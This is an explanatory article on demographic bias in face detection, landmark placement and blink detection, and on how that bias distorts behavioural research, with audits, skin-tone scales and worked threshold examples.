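# Demographic bias in face, gaze and gesture tracking, and its effect on behavioural research

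## How software measures behaviour from video, and what bias means here

Psychologists, linguists and developmental scientists often study behaviour by filming people and then coding the film, which means that trained observers watch it and write down each smile, blink, glance or gesture. Coding every visible movement of the face can take an hour for one minute of film. Many researchers now leave part of this work to software, which finds faces, eyes, hands and bodies in the picture and computes from them what a participant did. This makes much larger studies possible. *Nonverbal Social Sensing* (Renier, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of smiling and brow furrowing that covered 740,984 people in 12 countries, far more than any team of coders could watch.

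The software works better on some faces and bodies than on others. It shows demographic bias when its errors are larger or more frequent for one group of participants than for another. A study can then report a difference in behaviour where only the measurement differed, or miss a real difference. Computer scientists have studied this bias most in face recognition, which identifies whose face is in a picture. Behavioural researchers want to know what the face is doing, so the findings from face recognition only partly apply to their work.

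### From the video to the number

Ana, an invented participant, talks to a researcher on a ten-minute video call. Her webcam records 30 frames a second, so the file holds 18,000 still pictures. The researcher wants to know how often Ana blinks, how much of the time she looks at the screen and how much she smiles.

The first step is face detection, in which software marks where a face is in an image without identifying the person. For each frame, the detector returns a rectangle around the face and a confidence score, which is its own rating, usually from 0 to 1, of how reliable the detection is. Frames that score below a cut-off are dropped. If Ana leans back out of the light for half a minute and 900 frames are dropped, 5 per cent of the data is lost, and no later step can recover it.

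A second model then places landmarks, which are points on the face such as the corner of an eye. In the free toolkit *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), this model computes a heat map for each landmark, in effect a probability for each position in the image, and takes the average position weighted by those probabilities. It therefore always outputs a position for the landmark, even if a hand or a fold of skin hides it.

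Such models learn from pictures on which people have marked the points by hand. Annotators marked 478 points on each of 33,792 images for the face model in MediaPipe, Google's toolkit, according to *Blendshapes GHUM* (2023). The trained model had an average normalised error of 2.71 per cent. The same average could result from error spread evenly over all faces or concentrated in a few kinds of face.

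Some researchers add a correction at this stage. *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face* (2024) used MediaPipe on webcam recordings and mapped each participant's landmarks onto one standard three-dimensional face with a least-squares fit. The fit corrects for differences in the distance and angle at which people sit, but it leaves most of the difference between one person's eyes and another's in the data.

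Next, a rule or a classifier turns the points into a behaviour. A blink rule may use the eye aspect ratio, which is the height of the eye opening divided by its width, and count a blink when the ratio falls below a fixed value. For smiles, a classifier trained on hand-coded video detects a raised lip corner, one of the visible facial movements called action units. A gaze estimator computes where Ana is looking. A pose estimator places points on the joints of her body or hands, and a further rule identifies gestures from those points. OpenFace 3.0 derives action units, gaze and emotion labels from one shared description of the face that includes the landmarks, so a misplaced eyelid landmark can affect all of them.

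Finally, the software reduces Ana's remaining 17,100 frames to averages, perhaps 14 blinks a minute, 71 per cent of the time looking at the screen and a mean smile intensity of 0.3. The researcher then analyses those three figures.

The tools that behavioural scientists use cover different stretches of this chain:

- OpenFace returns landmarks, action units and gaze direction for each frame; version 3.0 adds one of eight emotion labels.
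- MediaPipe returns 478 face landmarks and 52 scores, each from 0 to 1, for particular facial movements; separate models in the toolkit return points on the body and hands.
- FaceReader, a commercial program from the company Noldus, returns intensity scores for basic emotions and for action units.
- OpenPose returns the positions of joints in the body, hands and feet, along with points on the face, for everyone in the picture.
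- Infrared eye trackers are devices that light the eyes with infrared and return the point a person is looking at, many times a second, usually with the size of the pupil.
- Webcam eye tracking returns an estimate of the same point from ordinary webcam pictures, often in the participant's own browser.

### What counts as bias

Bias here means an error that differs systematically between groups, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is narrower than error in general, since every tool makes mistakes and many of them do little harm to a comparison between groups.

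The landmark on a participant's eyelid may sit slightly too high in some frames and too low in others, but most of this random noise cancels over thousands of frames. If the tool adds three blinks a minute to everybody's count, every count is wrong, but the differences between groups are still right. If it adds three blinks a minute only for participants with narrow eye openings, it creates a false difference between them and everyone else. Statisticians call this differential measurement error. Without it, the same score means the same behaviour in every group, which they call measurement invariance.

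A gap between groups in a tool's output can reflect a real difference in behaviour, so it doesn't prove bias. In the 12-country study that Renier and colleagues describe, women smiled more than men, and people in individualist cultures furrowed their brows more than people in collectivist ones. Those differences may well be real. Checking whether they are means comparing the output for each group with a standard, usually hand coding (annotation of the video by trained people). The standard can also be wrong. Renier and colleagues warn that an algorithm is only as good as the labels it learned from, and a test is likewise only as good as its labels.

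They also write that an algorithm, once it is running, treats women and men who show the same behaviour alike, whereas a human coder might not. The algorithm does apply the same rule to everyone, but the same behaviour can still produce different results. For example, a fixed cut-off for a closed eye works poorly for people whose open eyes measure close to it, because it doesn't adjust to the individual.

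We can compare the software with hand coding by counting frames. Suppose a coder checks 1,000 frames of Ana and 1,000 of Ben, a second invented participant, whose eye openings are narrower. Each has closed eyes in 50 frames.

| | Eyes closed (hand coding) | Tool marks "closed" | Eyes open (hand coding) | Tool marks "closed" by mistake | Closed, according to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 45 | 950 | 19 | 64 frames (6.4%) |
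| Ben | 50 | 45 | 950 | 95 | 140 frames (14.0%) |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a tool detects, which is 45 out of 50 (90 per cent) for both people. Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves unmarked, which is 931 out of 950 (98 per cent) for Ana and 855 out of 950 (90 per cent) for Ben. Ben closed his eyes exactly as much as Ana did, but the tool reports more than twice as much eye closure for him. This happens because open frames far outnumber closed ones, so even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than there are real events.

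Testing sensitivity alone (computer scientists call it recall) would not have shown this at all. Overall accuracy is not a much better guide, because a program that marked every frame as open would be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for this tool on Ben.

Singh, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis*, name four points where bias can enter: the training data, the preparation of the image, the training of the model, and the final prediction. Training data get most of the attention. Part of OpenFace 3.0 starts from a network trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs in which Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, found darker skin tones under-represented. This is a reason to test the toolkit on people with dark skin, but it doesn't predict the result, because the mix of faces in training is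 only loosely related to the errors afterwards. Singh and colleagues cite one face-recognition experiment in which training on a single group gave less biased results than training on a balanced set.

### Which groups

"Group" in this literature can mean self-reported ethnicity, skin tone, eye shape, age, sex or disability. These labels overlap, but the physical causes of error differ. Dark skin in a dim room gives the camera less contrast to work with. A narrow eye opening leaves the landmarks of the upper and lower lid only a few pixels apart. Facial palsy changes what a smile looks like on one side. A tool that fails on narrow eye openings may pass a test that compares accuracy across skin tones, because people with narrow eye openings have many different skin tones and the failures would be spread across the skin tone categories.

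The labels used in a test therefore limit what it can find. Google's (2021) fact sheet for a MediaPipe face detector reports results by world region (17 in all), perceived gender and perceived skin tone, but not by eye shape, age or disability. Region may be a rough proxy for eye shape.

Ethnicity has the opposite weakness, since it combines many physical traits. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) recounts the objection that comparisons between African-American and Caucasian face images mix skin tone with face shape, so either could cause a gap in accuracy. It adds hairstyle as another possible cause. Singh and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Muthukumar that isolated one trait by artificially varying the skin tone in face images and running gender-classification software on them. Skin tone alone did not explain the gap between groups.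 This is a reason not to assume that skin tone is the cause, but classifying gender is a different task from detecting a blink or a smile, so the experiment can't settle whether the same holds for those.

It also matters who supplies the label, because people report how they identify, while an annotator reports what a stranger sees on a screen. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) presents Casual Conversations, a set of videos of 3,011 people for testing software. The participants gave their own age and gender, and annotators judged their skin tone from the recordings.

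### Skin tone scales and the people who apply them

The annotators of Casual Conversations used the Fitzpatrick scale, the older of the two scales in common use. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to help set doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin. It originally had four types, and a 1988 revision added types V and VI for darker skin. The types describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented and never burns. Computer scientists later used the scale to measure skin colour, usually by asking annotators to judge a person's type from a photograph.

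The Fitzpatrick scale measures skin colour poorly even when people answer questions about their own skin, as the scale originally required. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) used a calibrated colour meter on the faces of 345 volunteers who identified as Black or White. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in measured skin lightness, while self-reported race, which had only two categories, accounted for 72 per cent.

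The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the newer scale, which Google released in 2022. The Monk scale has ten colour swatches from light to dark and covers dark skin in finer steps. An annotator picks the swatch that best matches the person in the picture.

Annotators disagree on both scales, mostly by one step. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to mugshot-style photographs of African-American men. All three agreed on 36 per cent of the images in one set and 31 per cent in another. Showing them example faces for each type did not help, and correcting the colours helped only a little. On the Monk scale, Matias and colleagues found that annotators agreed exactly 38.8 per cent of the time and to within one step 88 per cent of the time. The reliability coefficient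 was still high, at 0.939, because the sample held 100 people from each of the ten steps. Across so wide a spread, annotators can rank people almost identically while rarely choosing the same swatch.

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, are more optimistic. They pooled the ratings of trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, and the middle rating fell within one step of Monk's own judgement for all but one of 19 people. (Monk is a co-author, and most of the others worked at Google.) But ratings varied by region. In a smaller exercise with professional photographers, those in India placed one person at about steps 3 to 5, while those in the United States placed the same person at 5 to 7. The paper recommends ten ratings per image, two from each of five regions, rather than the usual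 three.

More ratings will average out disagreement between annotators but will not remove an error they share, and there is evidence of a large one. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin of eight people with a colour meter and asked 1,523 others to rate their skin tone from photographs. At equal measured lightness, raters placed White subjects about two steps lighter than Black subjects on the ten-step Monk scale. The bias appeared among Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters. The study used only eight faces, so the size of the effect could change with others, but its direction matches a smaller effect in self-ratings from more than 1,700 people. In those, White volunteers chose lighter swatches than Black volunteers whose skin measured the same.

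A skin tone label from a photograph is partly a judgement about race, which many researchers adopted skin tone to avoid. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, found that annotators agreed more when a picture showed a face than when it showed only skin, and suggest that the face may give them cues about race. *Skin Deep* also reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that used skin tone labels. Only nine described the labelling process, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people fell into each category. Four used racial terms to name the skin tones.

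Poor labels can also lead researchers to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated face-recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender, but not on race, then used a standard statistical procedure to choose the factors that best explained the scores. With readings from the colour meter, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2 per cent of runs and race in 16.5 per cent. With lightness taken from photographs by assorted cameras on different days, it selected race in 99.6 per cent of runs and lightness in 29.2 per cent. The photographs were too variable. One person's apparent lightness ranged over nearly 40 points from picture to picture, while the two groups' averages differed by 13 points.

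A single camera, constant lighting and a correction against a grey background raised the correlation between skin tone in photographs and colour meter readings from 0.45 to 0.92. Studies that run on participants' own webcams mostly cannot control these conditions the way a laboratory can, so their skin tone labels will stay approximate however many annotators they use.

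## Finding the face: missed detections and low confidence

A frame in which the detector finds no face usually drops out of the data. Detectors miss some people more often than others, and the size of the difference varies widely with the detector and the room's lighting.

### How a face detector works

Most current detectors are neural networks that process the whole picture in one pass. The steps below describe MediaPipe's detector. YOLO and RetinaFace, two detector families common in research, work in much the same way.

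1. The software shrinks the frame to a fixed size. In the short-range version, which Google recommends for selfie-like pictures, this is 128 by 128 pixels. A face that fills a tenth of the frame's width is then only about 13 pixels across.
2. The network starts from a fixed set of candidate boxes spread over the picture. For each box it computes how to shift and stretch it to fit a nearby face, and a confidence score for there being a face at all.
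3. The software discards every box that scores below a cut-off.
4. One face usually leaves several boxes, each slightly displaced. The software reduces them to one. In the usual method, it keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest box until no duplicates remain. MediaPipe's detector instead averages the overlapping boxes, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

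Overlap here means the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels out of 12,000, an overlap of 0.67. Auditors use the same measure to decide whether a detector found a face, typically requiring an overlap of at least 0.5 with a hand-drawn box. A face counted as "missed" may therefore be one that the detector found but framed badly.

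A face detector learns to assign confidence scores during training. *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes how training reduces the sum of two penalties, one for badly placed boxes and one for wrong scores. The usual penalty for a real face with score *p* is −log *p*, which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and 0.51 for a score of 0.60. Training lowers the total penalty over all the faces in the collection, so if one kind of face makes up only a twentieth of them, low scores on it add little to the total and can still be low when training ends.

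### Small differences in score, large differences in lost frames

A slightly lower score matters only for the frames it pushes below the cut-off, but the number of these can rise quickly. Suppose two participants, Carla and Dina, each record 18,000 frames. Carla's scores average 0.75 and Dina's 0.70, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Cut-off | Frames Carla loses | Frames Dina loses | Dina's losses relative to Carla's |
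|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 (0.6%) | 410 (2.3%) | 3.7 times |
| 0.6 | 1,203 (6.7%) | 2,856 (15.9%) | 2.4 times |
| 0.7 | 5,554 (30.9%) | 9,000 (50.0%) | 1.6 times |

At a cut-off of 0.5, a difference of 0.05 in the average score nearly quadruples the number of frames lost, because the cut-off falls in the thin tail of both distributions. A stricter cut-off lowers the ratio but widens the gap from about 300 frames to about 3,400. Researchers who compare data loss between groups should therefore check both the ratio and the gap.

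### Who is in the training images

Many face detectors are trained on WIDER FACE, a public collection of 32,203 photographs of parades, concerts, sports and other events, with boxes around 393,703 faces. It came without any information about who the people were. For *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), Moussi, Ronval and colleagues labelled 16,256 of the photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex, and about 71 per cent of the labelled set was White. *FairFace* (2019) cites an estimate that lighter-skinned faces made up around 80 per cent of most large face databases.

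There is some evidence that this imbalance contributes to detectors' poor performance on dark skin. Moussi and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector several times, each time leaving out one ethnic group but keeping the number of images the same. The detector trained without Black faces found 83.5 per cent of the Black faces in the test, compared with 85.7 per cent for the one trained without Asian faces and 86.5 per cent for the one trained without Indian faces. Including Black faces in the training set therefore improved their detection by two or three percentage points.

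That is smaller than the gap it would need to explain. The two detectors trained on Black faces still found 89 to 92 per cent of the faces in every other group. Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of training did not make detectors worse at finding them. The test pictures were similarly difficult for each group, which rules out one obvious explanation, though a single annotator assigned all the ethnic labels.

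Yang and colleagues also found lower detection rates for darker skin when they tested RetinaFace on WIDER FACE, using skin tone, age and gender labels from a commercial annotation service. To reduce such differences, they then gave faces from rare groups more weight in training. In the smaller of two versions of RetinaFace, the standard deviation of detection rates across skin tone groups fell from 1.31 to 0.98 percentage points, but across age groups it rose slightly, from 1.54 to 1.69.

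The detector did best on people aged 18 and under, even though they were a small part of the training set. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because children more often appear in clean portraits, in the middle of the picture. If they are right, how people are photographed can matter more than how many of them are in the training set.

### Exposure, low light and coverings

Cameras adjust their exposure to the scene, so they let in less light when the background is a white wall or a bright window. A dark-skinned face, which already reflects less light, can then be recorded in very few distinguishable shades. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that, in photographs taken under conditions typical of mugshots and passports, African-Americans were more likely to be underexposed and Caucasians overexposed. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports that better-matched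 brightness narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by roughly 30 to 58 per cent. Both papers study face recognition, so they don't show how exposure affects detection.

The best evidence on detection itself comes from *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), in which 624 volunteers stood in front of two automatic photo kiosks intended for travellers. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed with 44. The worse kiosk used a Haar cascade from the free library OpenCV. This older detector compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the image, such as the eyes and the cheeks below them.

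To find out whether the detector was the cause, they ran three free detectors on the pictures from the better kiosk and on controlled portraits of the same people, taken against a grey background.

| Detector | Missed in controlled portraits | Missed in kiosk pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, an older detector based on the directions of edges | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network run through OpenCV | 0% | 0% |

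On the kiosk pictures, Cook and colleagues estimated that the Haar cascade would miss 24.34 per cent of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.28 per cent of those with the lightest. A laboratory that tested it only on good portraits would have concluded that it works for everyone. The researchers measured skin lightness with a colour meter, so these results don't depend on anyone's judgement of a photograph.

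The 24 per cent figure is a logistic regression's prediction for the darkest skin in the range, not the miss rate for dark-skinned people in general. In that model, the log-odds of a miss were −4.00 for someone of average skin lightness without glasses or a head covering, and rose by 1.00 for each standard deviation of darker skin. The predicted miss rate is therefore 1.8 per cent at average lightness, 4.7 per cent at one standard deviation darker, and 24 per cent for the darkest skin, which was 2.87 standard deviations from the average. The last estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

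Glasses added 2.00 to the log-odds, as much as two standard deviations of darker skin, and a head covering added 1.46. Glasses alone thus raised the miss rate at average lightness from 1.8 to 11.9 per cent. Taken at its word, the model predicts about 27 per cent for a person with glasses whose skin is one standard deviation darker than average. (It assumes that the effects simply add up on the log-odds scale, which Cook and colleagues did not test.)

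Dlib, by contrast, often missed tall people. Its estimated miss rate rose from almost nothing for the shortest people to 22.8 per cent for the tallest, compared with 0.3 per cent for the lightest skin and 5.9 per cent for the darkest. A kiosk camera may capture tall people at an awkward angle. A detector can fail on a trait that researchers may not think to list as a demographic risk, even though height differs on average between men and women and between children and adults.

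Once the models included skin lightness, self-reported race did not improve the predictions for either detector. Cook and colleagues think the cause is how skin interacts with the camera. The good results on controlled portraits fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the volunteers had also taken off their glasses and head coverings and faced the camera directly.

The neural network missed no faces in 622 pictures, which is encouraging, especially as its files date from 2018 and are free. The true miss rate for people like those pictured is probably below about half a per cent. But they were cooperative adults standing on a marked spot. Participants who slump, turn away or sit in a dark bedroom are harder to detect, and Google's *Face Detection*, a fact sheet for the company's cloud detector, warns that the detector may miss poorly lit, blurred or partly hidden faces.

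There is little evidence on particular coverings. Cook and colleagues put everything that obstructed the head into one category, so their result can't separate the effect of a hijab from that of a baseball cap, and they did not record beards. Google's detector needs visible features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. A surgical mask hides the nose and mouth, while a hijab leaves all three features visible and mainly changes the outline of the face, so the two may not reduce detection equally.

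### Age, sex and skin tone in other audits

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the most often cited study of bias in face software. As Singh and colleagues describe, it tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. It did not test face detection. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the error rate exceeded 30 per cent for darker-skinned women and was close to zero for lighter-skinned men. A program can detect a woman's face and still label her a man, so these figures don't measure how many frames a behavioural study would lose.

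The first large audits of detection appeared a few years later. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) damaged each of 66,662 pictures in 75 ways, such as adding noise, blur or simulated weather. They ran three commercial and three academic detectors on the resulting five million images. All six detectors were less stable on darker skin, and five were less stable on dimly lit faces. The oldest group did worst in every comparison by age. Men did worse than women in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and dataset, and women did worse in four.

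Dooley and colleagues measured stability by comparing each detector's output on a damaged picture with its own output on the original. A detector that missed a face in both was not penalised. The results therefore show whose detections are fragile, which matters for grainy webcam video, but they can't be read as miss rates. The gap between lighter and darker skin disappeared in dimly lit pictures. Poor light may make detection fragile for everyone, in which case better lighting could help light-skinned participants first.

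Google's own tests found much smaller differences. Its 2021 fact sheet for a MediaPipe detector reports that it found 98 to 100 per cent of faces in each skin tone group, and 99.6 and 98.2 per cent for the two perceived genders. Each skin tone group had 100 pictures, so the worst result amounts to two missed faces. Google also took the test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, which makes the test easier. It tested its cloud detector on pictures from other sources and reports gaps of less than 3 points by skin tone, gender and age. The size, angle and obstruction of the face all had significant effects.

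*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that a newer YOLO model had equally small gaps and did slightly better on darker skin in the FACET collection, but it appears to have tested the detection of whole people rather than faces.

Yang and colleagues point out that people building face datasets typically gathered the pictures by running a face detector first. Any face that detector missed never entered the dataset, so even a careful audit using it will undercount misses. WIDER FACE does not have this problem, which is a reason to take seriously the gaps that Moussi and colleagues found there.

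Together, the audits support a disadvantage for dark skin that ranges from severe in old detectors under uneven light to a few percentage points or less in newer ones. The evidence on sex is weak but suggests a disadvantage for men. The YOLOv5 detector that Moussi and colleagues trained found 76 per cent of female faces and 73 per cent of male ones, but they note that two earlier audits disagreed about which sex was detected less often. At the worse of the two kiosks, the failure rate was 9.6 per cent for men and 4.8 per cent for women, but sex dropped out of the model once it included skin lightness, glasses, head coverings and age.

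Old age also increased failures at that kiosk, but it didn't predict misses by the free detectors, so the fault may lie elsewhere in the machine. A similar pattern appears in landmark detection, the next step after finding the face. In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction*, Parte, Valle and colleagues (2026) found that differences in landmark accuracy by race and gender disappeared after they accounted for head pose and the resolution of the face, but the larger errors for older people remained. Researchers studying ageing have at least as much reason to check their detector as those comparing cultures.

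### Dropping frames by their confidence score

Behavioural researchers mostly use existing detectors unmodified and choose only the settings, which can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that one detector, SCRFD, found no face in 14.9 per cent of a set of images that included many small faces from security cameras. Adding a second detector as a backup cut this to 3.4 per cent. Another system failed on 22 per cent because of its default minimum face size, and on 3.3 per cent after the researchers lowered it. Someone who saw only the remaining images would not know that difficult ones had been excluded.

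Research teams can set the cut-off deliberately, as Vadathya, Musaad and colleagues (2022) did in *An Objective System for Quantitative Assessment of Television Viewing Among Children*. They put a camera by the television and used a modified YOLO detector to find faces. Further software picked out the right child and estimated where the child was looking. The team tried different cut-offs on 10,000 frames and chose one at which the detector found 92.5 per cent of faces but also produced 0.79 false faces a second, among them cushions, cartoon characters and animals. They could accept this rate because the step that identified the child removed about 96 per cent of the false faces. A pipeline without such a step would need a stricter cut-off and would miss more real faces.

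In the families' homes, the detector found the child's face in 97.9 per cent of frames when the child was watching television but in only 86.1 per cent when the child wasn't, so the frames it lost were not a random sample. The faces it missed were usually tilted, partly hidden or in the dark.

The effect on a result depends on how the researcher treats the lost frames. If a child watches for half of 1,000 frames, then at those detection rates the software finds the face in about 490 frames of watching and 431 of not watching. If the researcher drops the lost frames, the child appears to watch 53 per cent of the time. If the researcher counts a missing face as not watching, the figure is 49 per cent, even with perfect gaze estimation afterwards. Both errors grow as more faces go missing, so results are more distorted for groups that lose more frames. Some researchers also exclude participants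 who lose too many frames, which changes who is in the study.

Vadathya and colleagues compared their system's viewing times with hand coding by race. For five Black children, the system's average was 7.6 minutes and the coders' was 13.3. For eight White children, the averages were 20.0 and 25.2 minutes. The system underestimated viewing time by 43 per cent for the Black children and 21 per cent for the White children, though the shortfall was between five and six minutes in both groups. The team did not test the difference statistically because there were so few children, and the shortfall includes errors in identifying the child and estimating gaze as well as missed faces.

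## Blinks and closed eyes

Psychologists have used blink rate as a sign of mental effort and of changes in emotion. Road-safety researchers look at how long each blink lasts, because sleepy drivers tend to close and reopen their eyes more slowly. Linguists mostly care about timing, since blinks can mark the end of a phrase or a change of speaker in both signed and spoken conversation.

People blink between 6 and 30 times a minute, and a blink usually lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds, according to figures cited in *Adjusting eye aspect ratio for strong eye blink detection based on facial landmarks* (Dewi, 2022). At 30 frames a second, a blink spans 3 to 12 frames. The eyelids move only a few pixels during a blink in an ordinary webcam picture, so small errors in the landmarks can lead to false blink detections.

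### The eye aspect ratio and the fixed threshold

Many blink detectors for ordinary video work from six landmarks on each eye. Points p1 and p4 mark the two corners, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie opposite them on the lower lid. The eye aspect ratio is

(|p2 − p6| + |p3 − p5|) / (2 |p1 − p4|)

where |p2 − p6| is the distance between those two points. The top of the fraction adds up two measurements of the height of the opening, and the 2 at the bottom turns the sum into an average. An eye that is 30 pixels wide and 9.6 pixels high at both places has a ratio of 0.32. If the person moves closer to the camera, height and width grow together and the ratio stays the same. When the lids close, it falls towards zero.

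According to *Blinking Beyond EAR* (Wolter, Berrio Perez and Shan, 2025), Soukupová and Čech, who introduced the eye aspect ratio in 2016, passed it to a trained classifier. The usual rule today is simpler and counts a blink when the ratio stays below a fixed threshold for a set number of frames. Dewi tested thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, both of which earlier researchers had used.

Two invented participants, Emil and Fay, illustrate the effect of a fixed threshold. Both look at the camera with their eyes open. Emil's ratio at rest is 0.32 and Fay's is 0.22. Jitter in the landmarks adds random noise to the ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.02 (0.6 of a pixel on an eye 30 pixels wide). The program counts a blink when the ratio is below 0.20 for at least three frames in a row, at 30 frames a second.

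Emil's resting value is six standard deviations above the threshold, so he almost never gets a false blink. Fay's is only one standard deviation above it, so her ratio drops below 0.20 in 15.9 per cent of frames even though her eyes are open. The chance that three consecutive frames are all below the threshold is 0.159 × 0.159 × 0.159, or 0.4 per cent. A new run can start only after a frame above the threshold, which happens 84.1 per cent of the time. With 1,800 frames in a minute, Fay gets 1,800 × 0.841 × 0.004, or about six false blinks per minute.

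Six a minute is as many real blinks as some people make, and enough to distort a comparison between groups. The number also changes very quickly with the resting ratio:

| Resting ratio | Open-eye frames below 0.20 | False blinks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.24 | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.23 | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| 0.22 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 0.21 | 30.9% | 37 |
| 0.20 | 50.0% | 113 |

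A fixed threshold therefore harms only a few people, but severely. A test on a sample with hardly anyone below 0.23 would not detect the problem.

These figures assume that noise is independent from frame to frame. Real noise is correlated, because a shadow, a slight turn of the head or a badly placed landmark usually lasts for several frames, so requiring three frames in a row gives much less protection. If the noise changed only every third frame, a minute would have 600 separate values, and one low value would be enough for a false blink. Fay would get about 80 false blinks a minute, while Emil would still get practically none. If each value lasted a full second, Fay would get about eight, but all of them would be far longer than a normal blink, and a program with an upper limit on blink length would discard them.

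Some studies measure the share of time the eyes are closed, a common sign of drowsiness. This measure typically has no three-frame rule to filter out brief dips, so every frame below the threshold counts as closed. Fay would appear to have her eyes closed for 16 per cent of the time without blinking once. In the four videos for which Dewi gives hand-coded figures, people's eyes were fully closed in only 1 to 3 per cent of frames.

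A fixed threshold also means that what counts as a blink differs from person to person. Emil's eye opening has to shrink by 38 per cent before his ratio reaches 0.20, but Fay's has to shrink by only 9 per cent. A partial blink or slight squint may therefore be counted as a blink for Fay but not for Emil.

### A threshold for each person

One fix is to measure each participant's open eyes first. A researcher can take the median ratio over a stretch of video and set the threshold at, say, 70 per cent of it. The median works even if the participant blinks, since the eyes are open in almost every frame. The researcher doesn't have to classify the participant's eye shape or ethnicity.

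Emil's threshold becomes 0.224 and Fay's 0.154. With independent noise, neither now gets false blinks in any realistic recording. With noise that lasts three frames, Fay's false blinks drop from about 80 a minute to one every three or four minutes, while Emil would get one about every 35 hours. Fay still gets more because the same jitter is larger in proportion to her narrower eye opening.

Lowering the threshold can also cause missed blinks. The landmarks of the two lids rarely meet exactly, so suppose a closed eye has a ratio of 0.12 for both people. Fay's threshold is then only 1.7 standard deviations above her closed value, and 4.5 per cent of her closed frames will look open. If a blink has three closed frames and the noise is independent, the program misses about 13 per cent of Fay's blinks and almost none of Emil's. Fay's ratio changes by only 0.10 between open and closed, compared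 with 0.20 for Emil, and no choice of threshold can make up for that. A sharper picture or a camera closer to the face might help if it reduces the jitter.

Nor does a personal threshold help when something other than a blink changes the ratio. Three common causes are:

- Smiling pushes the cheeks up and raises the lower lid. The ratio drops for as long as the smile lasts, and ordinary jitter can then carry it below the threshold.
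- Looking down lowers the upper lid. Someone who reads from notes or looks at a keyboard can appear to have closed eyes.
- Tilting the head up or down makes the opening look flatter to the camera, while turning it sideways makes the eye look narrower from corner to corner and so raises the ratio.

We can estimate the effect of head position by treating the eye as a flat surface. A nod of 30 degrees multiplies its visible height by 0.87. Fay's open-eye ratio falls to 0.19, below the fixed threshold, while Emil's falls only to 0.28. With personal thresholds, both can nod by about 45 degrees before their open eyes count as closed. The error remains but no longer depends on eye shape. Turning the head 40 degrees to the side instead raises the ratio by 31 per cent. Fay's closed eyes then measure 0.157, just above her own threshold, and the program misses her blinks.

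A researcher could update the resting value continuously, for example from the last minute of video. That would partly adjust for a long smile or a change of posture, but it would also adjust for the slowly drooping eyelids that drowsiness researchers are trying to detect.

Dewi tried the idea on four videos, calculating a separate threshold for each from the ratios of open and closed eyes. Three came from public collections, and the fourth was a one-minute recording of a driver in Taiwan with small eyes and glasses.

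| Video | Blinks (hand coding) | Blinks at 0.3 | Frames marked closed at 0.3 | Video's own threshold | Blinks at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking Face | 61 | 78 | 21% | 0.247 | 58 |
| Eyeblink8, video 4 | 31 | 54 | 20% | 0.292 | 54 |
| Eyeblink8, video 8 | 30 | 124 | 19% | 0.211 | 51 |
| Driver with small eyes and glasses | 14 | 93 | 49% | 0.210 | 6 |

At a fixed threshold of 0.3, the program overcounted for everyone, but most of all for the driver. It marked nearly half of the driver's frames as closed, compared with about a fifth in the other videos. At 0.2, it found only 42 of the 61 blinks in the Talking Face video and 15 of the 31 in video 4. No single threshold suited all these people, whose individual thresholds ranged from 0.21 to 0.29.

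Finding 6 of the driver's 14 blinks at the personal threshold does not show that the program worked even modestly well. The program marked 56 frames as closed and the annotators marked 58, but with the published accuracy of 93.9 per cent, those counts imply that the two sets had only one frame in common. A program that never marked an eye as closed would have scored 96.8 per cent. Either the program missed nearly every real blink, or the annotations were misaligned with the video. The result for video 8 is impossible, because the program supposedly marked more frames as closed at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.3.

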